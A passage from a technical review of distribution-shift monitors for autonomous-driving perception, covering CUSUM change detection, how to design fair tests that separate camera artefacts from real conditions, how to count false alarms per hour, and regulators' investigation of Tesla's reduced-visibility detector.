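CODiT's average delay was zero windows in fog and snow and 1.4 at night. A delay of zero means that the first window labelled as shifted set off an alarm, but that window spans 16 frames. The threshold also flagged 5% of ordinary windows. With a new window every tenth of a second, that would mean a false alarm about every two seconds on average, so these delays are weak evidence of how quickly CODiT would detect a shift at a usable threshold.

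CODiT also beat the optical-flow method on frozen video and on real videos of drifting cars, while both autoencoder monitors did poorly on frozen video. Engineers could detect an exact freeze by checking whether two consecutive images are identical, because sensor noise normally makes them differ. The drift result is better evidence for CODiT, because no single frame reveals drifting. In a smaller version with five p-values, AUROC on the drift videos was 0.908 with all five changes and 0.848 to 0.877 with three.

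### Quickest change detection

In quickest change detection, engineers choose an alarm rule by trading detection delay against mean time to false alarm. Detection delay is the time from the start of a shift to the alarm, and mean time to false alarm is the average wait for an alarm when no shift occurs. They set the shortest acceptable mean time to false alarm, then look for the rule that meets it with the least delay.

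The standard rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. If $f$ is the density of ordinary scores and $g$ the density of shifted ones, the sum after frame $t$ is

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(s_t)}{f(s_t)}\right)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. Ordinary frames lower $W_t$ on average and shifted frames raise it. Because $W_t$ can't fall below zero, an hour of ordinary driving doesn't delay the next alarm, as it does with the power martingale.

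For independent scores, setting $b = \ln(1/\alpha)$ keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. The delay is then roughly $b/D$ frames, where $D$ is the average amount that a shifted frame adds. One false alarm an hour at ten frames a second means α = 1/36,000 and $b$ = 10.5. If each shifted frame adds 0.5, the delay is about 21 frames. Allowing only one false alarm in 100 hours raises the delay to about 30 frames. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore adds less than one second to the delay, provided that the scores are independent and $f$ and $g$ are right.

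#### Results from trajectory prediction

The best driving example comes from trajectory prediction, in which a network forecasts where nearby vehicles will go. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee et al., 2024) applies CUSUM to the network's prediction error, not to its activations. On nuScenes, the network forecasts 12 positions half a second apart, so its average error isn't known until six seconds after the forecast. A shift score is available as soon as the monitor has processed the frame.

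They created shifts by slightly altering a vehicle's recorded path, then compared the rules at the same mean time to false alarm. CUSUM took 3 samples to detect a shift when $f$ and $g$ were both known, and 8 with rough approximations of both. A rule that compares each error with a moving average took 15, and a chi-square test took 50. In a separate demonstration with a threshold of 7, the shift began at step 490 and the alarm came at step 504.

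Nobody knows $g$ for an unforeseen shift, so Guo and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the errors rise by a fixed minimum amount. It worked when the assumed rise was 1 and the real one 2.5, but failed when the assumed rise was 5 or 10. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each shifted frame adds κη − κ²/2 on average, where κ is the assumed rise and η is the real one. This average is 2 for κ = 1, zero for κ = 5 and −25 for κ = 10, which explains the failures. Engineers should therefore assume the smallest rise they want to detect.

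A single description of ordinary driving can also be too crude. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that ordinary errors alternate between a low and a high mode, and switch more often at busy junctions than on highways. They keep a separate sum and threshold for each mode. This cut the detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps in simulations where modes tended to persist, but only from 12.3 to 11.8 when the mode never changed.

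The 11.2-step result had a mean time to false alarm of about 2,200 steps, which is less than four minutes at ten steps a second. The method also infers the mode from the same error it tests, so a shift that raises errors to the level of a busy junction could pass as ordinary city traffic.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require knowing $g$. The method collects errors in blocks of 50, compares pairs of consecutive errors with pairs from ordinary driving, and adds up the differences with CUSUM. Its guarantee allows the mode at one step to depend on the previous mode, but assumes that errors within a mode are independent, so it doesn't cover near-identical frames.

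At similar mean times to false alarm, this method reduced the delay by 15% to 35%. Some reported delays are only about 17 steps, which is hard to explain unless the blocks overlap in practice, because separate blocks of 50 would allow an alarm only once every 50 steps.

### Sudden and gradual shifts

The best rule depends on how quickly the score rises. The next table compares a single-frame threshold with CUSUM for independent, normally distributed scores. It assumes ten frames a second and at most one false alarm an hour, with CUSUM set to detect rises of at least one standard deviation. The delays are approximate averages, in frames.

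| Sudden rise in the score | Single-frame threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 820 | 21 |
| 2 standard deviations | 47 | 8 |
| 3 standard deviations | 7 | 5 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 | 3 |

CUSUM detects small rises in the score much faster than a single-frame threshold, but the threshold is faster when the rise is very large. Entering an unfamiliar dark tunnel or getting mud on the lens could cause a very large rise. A car travelling at 100 km/h passes through a 300-metre tunnel in about 11 seconds, so a rule that needs a long run of frames may not warn until the car is almost out. A thin film of dirt raises the score less but stays on the lens, so CUSUM is better suited to detecting it. A vehicle can run both rules, with half of the allowed false alarms assigned to each.

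Detecting a slow change such as dusk requires a long memory and a fixed reference. Slow drift was the hardest case for most of the methods that Guo and Su compared. If dusk raises the average score by two standard deviations over 20 minutes, a rule that compares each frame with the previous ten seconds will miss the change, as will a self-adjusting threshold. CUSUM compares every frame with the original ordinary driving, so small differences can add up.

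Scores can also add up when nothing is wrong, if the car spends a minute on one slightly unusual street. For slow shifts, engineers can reduce this risk by using only one frame every ten seconds. In the dusk example, CUSUM would then raise an alarm after about nine minutes, when the average score has risen by roughly one standard deviation. That delay is acceptable for dusk if the perception network still works in the fading light, but it would be far too long for a dirty lens.

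## Designing a test that shows what the monitor detects

Many published monitors separate two driving datasets almost perfectly, but the reason is often unclear. They may have detected fog or foreign roads, or only a different camera. A good test rules out such explanations in advance. Engineers can set it up in this order:

1. Fix the reference data, meaning the frames the monitor learns from and the conditions that count as ordinary.
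2. Divide the other ordinary drives into calibration and test drives that share no roads.
3. Choose the shifts, and reserve some that nobody uses for tuning.
4. Write down which frames count as positive.
5. Set the threshold from the calibration drives and leave it alone.
6. Run the test and report every condition separately.

### Splitting by drive and place

Holding out whole drives isn't enough if the same streets appear in both the training and test sets. A nearest-neighbour monitor that has stored Monday's frames of a street will give Tuesday's frames of it low scores, so its false alarm rate will be lower than it would be in a new district. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* therefore splits its landing images by runway, so none of the 79 runways in its test set appear in training or validation. Hodge and colleagues also want independent testers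 to verify a model on data that was not available during training.

The landing study also shows why a test needs unshifted frames from new places. Its check of brightness and three other image properties rejected 40% of the test images with light fog, but it also rejected 19% of the same images without fog, so the fog accounts for only about half of the 40%. Some of the rejected images without fog show approaches outside the permitted flight path, so those rejections aren't all false alarms.

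### Sources of shifted frames

| Source | What can stay the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption | Scene, traffic and camera | May not resemble real weather |
| Simulator | Everything except the chosen condition | Rendered images differ from camera images |
| Real bad weather | Camera and roads | Traffic and season often change too |
| Another country's dataset | Very little | The camera changes along with the roads |

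Synthetic corruption lets engineers increase the severity step by step and see where alarms begin. The landing study uses five kinds of corruption, each at three strengths. But a synthetic effect can differ from the real condition it imitates. For example, synthetic raindrops on the lens don't look like real wet roads.

A simulator can replay the same drive with and without the monitor, which no road test can do, but Ferreira and colleagues warn of significant differences between simulated and real scenes. They also cite evidence that tests on recorded data are too optimistic, because some safety violations appear only when the simulated car reacts to the network's output.

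Real weather is the most convincing source of distribution shift for a test, but some conditions are scarce in driving datasets. According to *DriveDiTFit* (Tu et al., 2024), about 22% of nuScenes is rainy and 12% was recorded at night, while KITTI contains only clear daytime driving. Even BDD100K has only about 0.1% fog.

nuScenes offers a cleaner comparison between countries than two separate datasets. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that nuScenes covers Boston and Singapore, so engineers could build a monitor from Boston frames and test it on Singapore frames from the same camera position. They should use only dry daytime frames from both cities, or they may measure a difference in weather or light.

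### Recognizing the camera instead of the scene

Neural networks are very good at telling datasets apart. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that a network identified which of three large web collections a photograph came from with 84.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, and twenty people scored 45.4% on the same task.

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) attribute much of this success to image resolution. The collections' images start at different resolutions, and scaling them to a common size leaves faint traces of the original size. Networks could use these traces to tell datasets apart even on computer-generated images with no meaningful content. When the researchers instead grouped the real photographs by their DINOv2 features, the groups matched the collections little better than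 chance. The problem could be worse in driving than in these web photographs, because a whole driving dataset may come from one camera model.

Compression differences can also reveal which group an image belongs to. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, all the real images in one test set shared one JPEG compression table and all the generated ones shared another. A program could have separated them perfectly using the file headers alone. One detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on this set, but it is unclear how much of that came from compression.

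The same doubt applies to the near-perfect results for monitors trained on Cityscapes and tested on KITTI, A2D2 or Indian roads. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, dropped two popular test sets because obvious image artefacts made detection trivial.

#### Controls

The best control is to vary the camera and the condition separately. Suppose a monitor built on clear frames from camera A has these alarm rates:

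| | Clear day | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 1% | 80% |
| Camera B | 75% | 98% |

A test that compared only clear frames from A with foggy frames from B would give a fog detection rate of 98%. However, the full table shows that changing the camera alone causes alarms on 75% of frames. The monitor does detect fog, but a fair estimate of its detection rate is 80%.

If only one dataset contains the condition, engineers can at least crop all images to the same shape, scale them to the same size and save them at the same JPEG quality. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) shows that this helps. In its original test, heavy compression implausibly seemed to improve one detector's AUROC by 0.022. The real images were already JPEG files and the generated ones were not, so compression affected the two groups differently. Re-encoding all images at one quality halved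 the increase to 0.011, and nearly all of the remaining increase came from a single image generator. Matched processing can't remove every difference, because traces of the original resolution survive resizing.

As a crude baseline, engineers can also score each frame by its file size or average brightness and compute the AUROC. If it matches the monitor's AUROC, the test provides no evidence that the monitor responds to anything more complicated.

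The test should also include harmless changes, to check for false alarms. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) suggests using a simulator to change the colour of surrounding traffic, which should not count as a novel situation. Editing real photographs would be riskier, because the editing leaves traces of its own. Other good candidates are frames from a second camera of the same model and the recompressed calibration frames suggested earlier for encoder monitors. Engineers should compare alarm rates on the original and altered frames at the same threshold.

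### Deciding what counts as positive

According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), researchers have used three rules to decide which images with covariate shift are out-of-distribution. The first counts all of them, the second none, and the third only those that the network misclassifies. A monitor that reliably flags fog would do well under the first rule and badly under the second. Under the third, its result would depend on how often the perception network misclassifies foggy images.

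Published scores depend heavily on which images count as in-distribution. OpenOOD v1.5 has a "full-spectrum" test that counts corrupted and restyled photographs as in-distribution if their object classes are familiar. The AUROC of plain network confidence for detecting unfamiliar classes that resemble familiar ones fell from 0.760 in the standard test to 0.608 in this one. The full-spectrum rule is reasonable for a classifier that should recognize a dog in a blurry photograph, but a monitor meant to warn of a blurry camera should be tested with blurred images counted as out-of-distribution.

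The choice depends on what the alarm should mean. Borderline frames also need a decision. If engineers decide whether dusk counts as night after seeing the scores, they can easily convince themselves of whichever answer improves the result. It is safer to define night by the sun's position and fog by visibility in advance, and to report dusk and thin haze separately.

### Holding out whole kinds of shift

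Engineers tune some monitors' settings, such as the threshold or the choice of layer, on examples of shift. Good results on one kind of shift are weak evidence about another, so tuning on fog in Munich and testing on fog in Hamburg isn't enough to show that the monitor detects other kinds.

Zhang and colleagues found that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training ones. One method trained a CIFAR-100 classifier on extra photographs resembling one of the test sets. On test images close to the familiar classes, its AUROC was 0.883, compared with 0.802 for the relative Mahalanobis distance, which used no outliers. On more distant images, such as digits and textures, it scored lower than the Mahalanobis method, at 0.814 against 0.829. The benchmark's first version allowed the same outlier categories in training and testing, which its developers say turned detection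 into ordinary supervised classification. The new version keeps the test outlier categories out of both training and tuning.

Engineers can tune the monitor on some kinds of shift and test it on others. For example, they might tune on fog and sensor noise, then test on night, snow, a dirty lens and another country. If they have only a few kinds, they can leave out each one in turn, tune on the rest, test on the one left out and report all the results, including the worst. Fog, haze and low contrast should count as one kind because tuning on any of them prepares the monitor for the others.

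FPR95 uses the test frames to set the threshold, which a vehicle can't do. Engineers should therefore also report the false alarm rate that the calibrated threshold produces on the ordinary test drives.

### Detection at low false alarm rates

Two monitors with the same AUROC can detect very different shares of shifted frames at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose monitor A scores 90% of shifted frames above every ordinary frame and the other 10% below every ordinary frame. Monitor B scores 10% of ordinary frames above every shifted frame and the other 90% below every shifted frame. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. With a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary frames, A detects 90% of the shifted frames and B detects none.

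A monitor can have a good AUROC and still miss most unfamiliar images at a low false alarm rate. Henriksson and colleagues used a classifier's confidence to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from other small photographs. The AUROC was 0.857, but at a 5% false alarm rate the monitor detected only 28.4% of the unfamiliar images. To restore the classifier's original accuracy of 91.9%, the monitor had to reject 77% of the images, although half of the images came from CIFAR-10. For driving, a useful report gives the detection rate at much lower false alarm rates, such as 1% and 0.1%, and at the threshold the vehicle will use.

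### Confidence intervals over scenes

Neighbouring frames repeat the same evidence in a test, as they do in calibration. If $n$ frames come from scenes of $m$ frames each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between alarms within a scene, the test is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. A test on 150 nuScenes scenes with 40 labelled frames each has 6,000 frames. Suppose 5% of them set off false alarms. Treating the frames as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5, the 6,000 frames are worth only 293 and the interval widens to ±2.5 points. If all frames in a scene behave alike, it is ±3.5 points.

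Engineers can compute a 95% interval for the false alarm rate or AUROC without estimating the correlation. They can draw 150 scenes at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, recompute the metric, and do this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two monitors, they should use the same draws for both and look at the difference, since a hard scene tends to affect both. If a few streets supply many of the scenes, it is better to draw streets instead of scenes.

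This method fails when there are no alarms, because every draw gives zero. If $N$ independent scenes produce no alarms, the true share of scenes with an alarm could still be as high as about $3/N$, at 95% confidence. The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, according to *DatasetEquity* (2023). A monitor that raised no alarms in these scenes could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 0.26% of scenes, or about one every two hours of driving.

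### Existing tools and measures

No existing tool covers this whole procedure for driving frames. The two largest collections of monitors, OpenOOD and Monitizer, are for image classifiers. OpenOOD v1.5 compares about 40 methods by AUROC on CIFAR and ImageNet photographs. No method was best in every comparison, so engineers can use the results to draw up a shortlist, but not to choose a driving monitor.

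*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) provides 19 monitors and a program that tunes them for a chosen kind of shift while ensuring they still accept a minimum share of ordinary images. The program can make noisy, blurred or rotated copies of any dataset, and it reports the results for each kind separately. This matters because a monitor's performance can vary widely between kinds of shift. On handwritten digits, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.89 with added noise, 0.20 with increased contrast and 0.00 with inverted colours. The original Mahalanobis score had AUROCs of 0.62, 0.64 and 1.00 on the same three sets.

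Monitizer is the more adaptable of the two because engineers can load their own network and frames into it. But several of its scores need one predicted class per image, which a street scene doesn't have. Its confidence intervals also treat every image as independent, so they would be too narrow for video.

The 2019 framework by Henriksson and colleagues suits whole driving frames better because it only requires one score per image. It combines six test cases with seven measures, including detection at a 5% false alarm rate. In one case, the shifted images are the simulated highway images from the ordinary test set with fog added, so the monitor can't be detecting a change of camera or road. A variational autoencoder scored a perfect AUROC of 1 on both the foggy images and simulated city streets, so these cases are too easy to rank good monitors. The framework defines harder cases with real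 night and rain videos, but the paper gives no results for them.

#### Safety gain and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure what a monitor does for the vehicle. Safety gain is the hazard it removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to alarms. In the simplest version, these are shares of all frames:

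- safety gain: the output was wrong and the monitor raised an alarm
- residual hazard: the output was wrong and there was no alarm
- availability cost: the output was right and the monitor raised an alarm

One study tested a pedestrian detector in CARLA, with a monitor that checked image contrast and sudden changes in the detected boxes. The availability cost was only 0.065 when counted by frame, but 0.800 when counted by what happened to the car, because the first alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Accidents occurred in 15% of the 53 runs without the monitor, which prevented half of them. A real car might slow down or drive on after an alarm, so 0.800 is a pessimistic figure, but the frame count clearly missed most of the lost availability.

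These measures work for whole driving frames, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies them to a driving perception monitor. However, they can be misleading when the goal is to detect shift. In the landing study, the image-property monitor rejected almost every image with added noise, whether weak or strong. Its availability cost still fell from 0.679 with weak noise to 0.184 with strong noise, because strong noise left the runway detector with few correct outputs for the monitor to reject. For a shift monitor, engineers should therefore also report the plain alarm rate in each condition.

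### An example protocol

Suppose a supplier tests a monitor for a front-camera detector trained on dry and rainy daytime drives in 40 German cities. Every drive lasts 20 minutes.

| Step | Choice |
|---|---|
| Meaning of an alarm | Conditions absent from the training drives |
| Reference data | One frame every five seconds from the training drives |
| Score | Distance to the 50th-nearest reference frame |
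| Tuning | Synthetic fog and noise on 50 extra drives, used only to choose the layer |
| Calibration | 200 ordinary drives in ten other cities |
| Threshold | Tenth-highest of the 200 drive maxima, for false alarms in about 5% of drives |
| Ordinary test | 300 drives in 15 further cities |
| Held-out shifts | 60 drives each at night, in snow, with a smeared lens and in Spain, all with the same camera model |
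| Harmless changes | The 300 ordinary drives recompressed, and 60 new ordinary drives with a second camera unit |
| Main results | Share of drives with an alarm and the delay, for each condition |
| Secondary results | AUROC, and frame detection at false alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% |

If 15 of the 300 ordinary drives contain a false alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of such drives is about 3% to 8%. If the monitor detects 57 of the 60 night drives, the interval for its detection rate is about 86% to 98%. Both intervals assume that drives are independent, so the supplier should also check whether one city accounts for most of the false alarms.

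The harmless changes help explain the Spanish result. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm on 50 of the 60 Spanish drives. If it also raises one on 30 of the 60 ordinary drives with the second camera unit, the Spanish alarms may come largely from differences between cameras, and the supplier should repeat the Spanish drives with the original unit. If it raises an alarm on only 3 of those 60 ordinary drives, the roads, traffic and light in Spain are a much better explanation.

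## Counting false alarms in ordinary driving

A low false positive rate per frame can produce many false alarms. At ten frames a second, a car records 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that flags 5% of ordinary frames flags 1,800 an hour. Cheng's standard and robust race-track monitors had false positive rates of 0.62% and 0.125%, which on ordinary roads would mean 223 and 45 flagged frames an hour.

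A driver would hear fewer alarms than that, because flagged frames tend to come in clusters. If a car follows a hay wagon for two seconds, 20 nearly identical frames may all exceed the threshold, but the driver hears one alarm.

### From flagged frames to alarm events

An alarm event begins with a flagged frame and ends once the score has stayed below the threshold for a set time, such as five seconds. Without that waiting time, a score that hovers around the threshold would produce many separate alarms. An event is a false alarm if the condition the monitor should detect is absent throughout.

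The number of events depends heavily on how the flagged frames cluster. The table gives hourly figures for two cases. In one, each frame has the same independent chance of exceeding the threshold. In the other, flagged frames come in well-separated runs of 20.

| False positive rate | Flagged frames | Events, independent frames | Time in alarm, independent frames | Events, runs of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
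| 5% | 1,800 | 139 | 92% | 90 |
| 0.62% | 223 | 164 | 27% | 11 |
| 0.125% | 45 | 42 | 6% | 2 |

If frames are independent, the 5% monitor produces fewer events than the 0.62% monitor, but only because its alarms merge. Engineers should therefore report the share of driving time spent in alarm as well as the number of events.

Real scores fall between these two cases, so engineers can't calculate the event rate from the per-frame rate alone. They have to count events in continuous recordings.

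### RiskMonitor's false alarms on nuScenes

The November 2026 version of *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts RiskMonitor's false alarms in ordinary driving. Because RiskMonitor predicts collisions rather than distribution shift, its detection rates reveal little about shift monitors, but the same counting method would suit them.

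The test scores two frames a second from the 150 nuScenes validation scenes. Collisions are hypothetical, and a frame counts as a collision frame if the path planned by a driving network would have brought the car within one metre of another road user in the next three seconds. Consecutive collision frames form one collision episode, and consecutive frames with an alarm form one alarm event. An alarm event is false if no collision frame occurs during it or in the three seconds after it. A collision episode counts as detected if an alarm occurs at any time from three seconds before it starts until it ends.

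Xiong and colleagues then set the threshold to produce a chosen rate of false alarm events. Because alarms merge, a monitor that flagged every frame would produce only one event per scene. They therefore lowered the threshold and stopped just before the event rate first exceeded the target. The table shows the percentage of collision episodes that the better of RiskMonitor's two versions detected with four driving networks.

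| Driving network | One false alarm every 2 minutes | One every minute | One every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 52.7 | 68.8 | 83.9 |
| VAD | 33.6 | 45.5 | 70.9 |
| GenAD | 47.8 | 68.7 | 77.4 |
| SparseDrive | 54.0 | 58.4 | 73.4 |

RiskMonitor has an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 for every network, but it misses about half of the collision episodes even at a rate of one false alarm every two minutes, or 30 an hour. The networks' plans entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds.

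The individual percentages are uncertain because each network had only 67 to 115 collision episodes. For UniAD at the lowest false alarm rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from 40.6% to 65.1%. A simple rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps the predicted positions of other road users was often nearly as good as RiskMonitor. RiskMonitor was significantly better in only four of the 12 comparisons.

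Xiong and colleagues also let RiskMonitor brake the car in a simulator, which cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. The thresholds in this test flagged between 6% and 20% of the safe moments in the validation scenes, and the first alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Every simulated scene was designed to be dangerous, so the test could not measure the effects of needless stops in ordinary traffic.

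The nuScenes validation scenes add up to 50 minutes of driving. Xiong and colleagues point out that this is too short to measure a false alarm rate that would matter in real use, such as one an hour. A monitor with that rate would have a 43% chance of raising no false alarms in 50 minutes.

### False alarms per hour in BATON

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a longer test, drawn from 204.9 hours of everyday driving by 173 drivers whose cars can steer or keep their distance automatically. It uses 162.1 of those hours to test whether a model can predict, up to three seconds ahead, that the driver will switch the automation on or take back control. As with RiskMonitor, the models don't detect shift.

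The test drives cover about 16 hours with automation on and 17 hours of manual driving. The table shows the percentage of events the best model caught at each allowed number of false alarms per hour.

| Event | 0.5 an hour | 1 an hour | 2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver switches automation on | 4.1 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| Driver takes over, pedal and steering inputs visible to the model | 26.7 | 28.1 | 32.3 |
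| Driver takes over, those inputs hidden | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The second row is better mainly because the model's input already shows the driver braking or steering. In the third row, the model must predict the takeover at least one second before the driver acts. It caught two of 92 takeovers at one false alarm an hour, so it is practically useless. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results are far below what a vehicle would need.

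The study counts false alarms by dividing driving without a takeover or switch-on into three-second blocks and counting every flagged block, so a 30-second false alarm counts about ten times. It also chooses each threshold on the test drives. A threshold fixed in advance could give a noticeably different false-alarm rate on new drives, particularly since the test has only 20 drivers.

BATON could also be useful for testing shift monitors. Wang and colleagues used V-JEPA 2, a foundation model for video, to compute features for all 162.1 hours of recordings, and they have published those features. A team could fit a density model to the road-camera features of some drivers and count alarm events on the drives of others. The recordings come from three generations of the same company's devices, so the team could also measure how many extra alarms a new device causes. Judging whether those alarms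 are false would be harder, because the dataset has no weather labels and Wang and colleagues release most of the raw video only after screening applicants.

### How much driving a test needs

The necessary length follows from the rate that engineers want to demonstrate. Suppose false alarm events occur independently, at an average rate of $r$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no alarm satisfies

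$$e^{-rT} = 0.05, \qquad r = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If a monitor raises no false alarms in $T$ hours, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below about $3/T$ per hour. With no false alarms, the 50 minutes of nuScenes would show only that the rate is below about 3.6 per hour, while BATON's 162.1 hours would show that it is below about one per 54 hours.

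The test must be longer if some false alarms occur. The table shows the hours needed to demonstrate each rate with 95% confidence.

| Rate to demonstrate | No false alarms | One false alarm | Five false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 3 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| One in 100 hours | 300 | 474 | 1,051 |
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 47,400 | 105,100 |

The monitor also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true false alarm rate is exactly one in 100 hours, it has a 5% chance of running for 300 hours without a false alarm. If its true rate is one in 1,000 hours, the chance is 74%.

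These figures assume that each hour provides independent evidence. Three hundred hours of the same commute don't, because a bridge that causes no false alarm on Monday will cause none on Tuesday. Cars also differ. Suppose one car in 20 has a slightly tilted camera that causes ten false alarms an hour. A test with ten cars has a 60% chance of including no such car, however long they drive, although the fleet averages one false alarm per car every two hours.

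Ten test cars that each drive eight hours a day would need just over a year to collect 30,000 hours, while 10,000 customer cars that each drive an hour a day would need three days. Manufacturers can run the monitor silently in customer cars, so that it records alarms without affecting the car. Reviewers then watch a short clip of each alarm and decide whether it was false. They should also watch a random sample of other clips, because they can't find the shifts that the monitor missed by reviewing only the alarms.

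### Evidence from cars on the road

Very little public evidence shows how many false alarms an hour a shift monitor would cause in ordinary driving. Published tests are usually far too short to measure this. The PolyYolo monitor's false alarm rate was measured on 100 ordinary frames, which would be ten seconds of driving at ten frames a second. The simulated braking tests with martingales had less than 13 minutes of driving. SelfOracle's false alarm rates in normal conditions work out to about 55 falsely flagged three-second windows an hour, or about two with its stricter threshold, but they were measured only on the simulated tracks it was trained on.

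Hashemi and colleagues developed their clustered Gaussian monitor within Hi-Drive, a large EU-funded driving project, with Audi among the contributors, but they tested it only on small photographs and traffic signs. Its false alarm rate in those tests was 10%, which would mean 3,600 wrongly flagged frames an hour at ten frames a second.

#### Tesla's reduced-visibility detector

US regulators have published some information about a related detector in customers' cars. It is part of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. The detector is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view and warn the driver. The published documents don't show whether it reads network activations, so it may work quite differently from the monitors in research papers.

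The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, identified in a preliminary investigation. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since developed an update to the poor-visibility detector, which its own analysis found might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

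The agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

These findings are serious evidence of missed or late warnings, but they can't provide a false alarm rate, because an investigation that starts from crashes doesn't sample the drives on which the detector warned for no reason. They can't provide a detection rate either, because the investigation also leaves out the foggy drives on which the detector worked.

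Tesla may have some of the missing figures. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, NHTSA asks for the thresholds of two versions of the detector and the counts of true and false positives and negatives for each. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. Finally, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which could be combined with a count of false alarms on the road to give a rate per mile. NHTSA set a deadline of August 12, 2026.

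In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert makes false alarms less annoying but correct warnings easier to miss.

NHTSA describes a similar problem with Summon, a Tesla feature that lets a user move the car with a phone app. In two incidents, Summon did not detect that a camera was blocked, and the car hit a parked vehicle. In January 2025, Tesla released software updates that reduced the number of missed blockages caused by snow or condensation. As with FSD, these incidents are misses, so they don't show how often the system raises false alarms.

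### Why ordinary driving sets off alarms

Each kind of harmless surprise is usually rare, but there are many kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd but harmless sight, such as a boat on a trailer or a street carnival, and a driver meets each kind once in 1,000 hours on average. The driver then sees one of them every hour on average. After 500 hours of training drives, about 61% of the kinds are still missing from the training data, so the car meets an unfamiliar kind about every 1.6 hours. After 2,000 hours, 14% are missing, and the car meets one about every 7.4 hours. If each unfamiliar sight causes an alarm, a threshold high enough to cut the rate to one in 100 hours would also miss real shifts of similar strength. More training data can reach that rate without this problem, but it takes about 4,600 hours in this example.

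Cheng attributes the false alarms on the race track to a limited sample of images and to random variation, such as slight changes in the light over the day. Accepting the activation patterns of additional validation images did not solve the problem.

New streets can also cause false alarms, even in a familiar city. Xiong and colleagues plotted UniAD's internal planning features for the training and validation scenes of nuScenes. The largest group of training points had a gap, and the validation points that filled it were false alarms. Such plots distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the features partly encode the particular drive and not just the kind of situation.

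Seasonal changes cause false alarms in many cars at once. A monitor calibrated between May and August may react to low sun and bare trees in November, so monthly false alarm rates are more informative than a yearly average.

Software updates can cause even more false alarms. If a manufacturer retrains the perception network, a channel that responded to road edges may now respond to something else. The stored means, ranges or training vectors then no longer describe the network's activations in ordinary driving, and the monitor may flag nearly every frame. Engineers have to rebuild the reference data and recalibrate the threshold for every new version of the network. A monitor with a separate encoder avoids this problem, but a new camera or a change in image processing can still affect it.

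A staged software update helps identify the cause of a rise in alarms. If half the fleet receives new software on Monday and only those cars raise more alarms on Tuesday, the software is probably responsible. If alarms rise equally in both halves, the weather or season is a more likely cause.

### Alarms for braking and alarms for collecting data

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends mostly on what the car does after an alarm. Suppose a car drives 400 hours a year and brakes at every alarm. One false alarm an hour would mean 400 needless brakings a year, and one every 100 hours would mean four. At one every 10,000 hours, an owner would experience a needless braking once every 25 years, but a fleet of a million such cars would have 40,000 a year. Each could cause a rear-end collision, depending on how hard the car brakes and how closely others follow.

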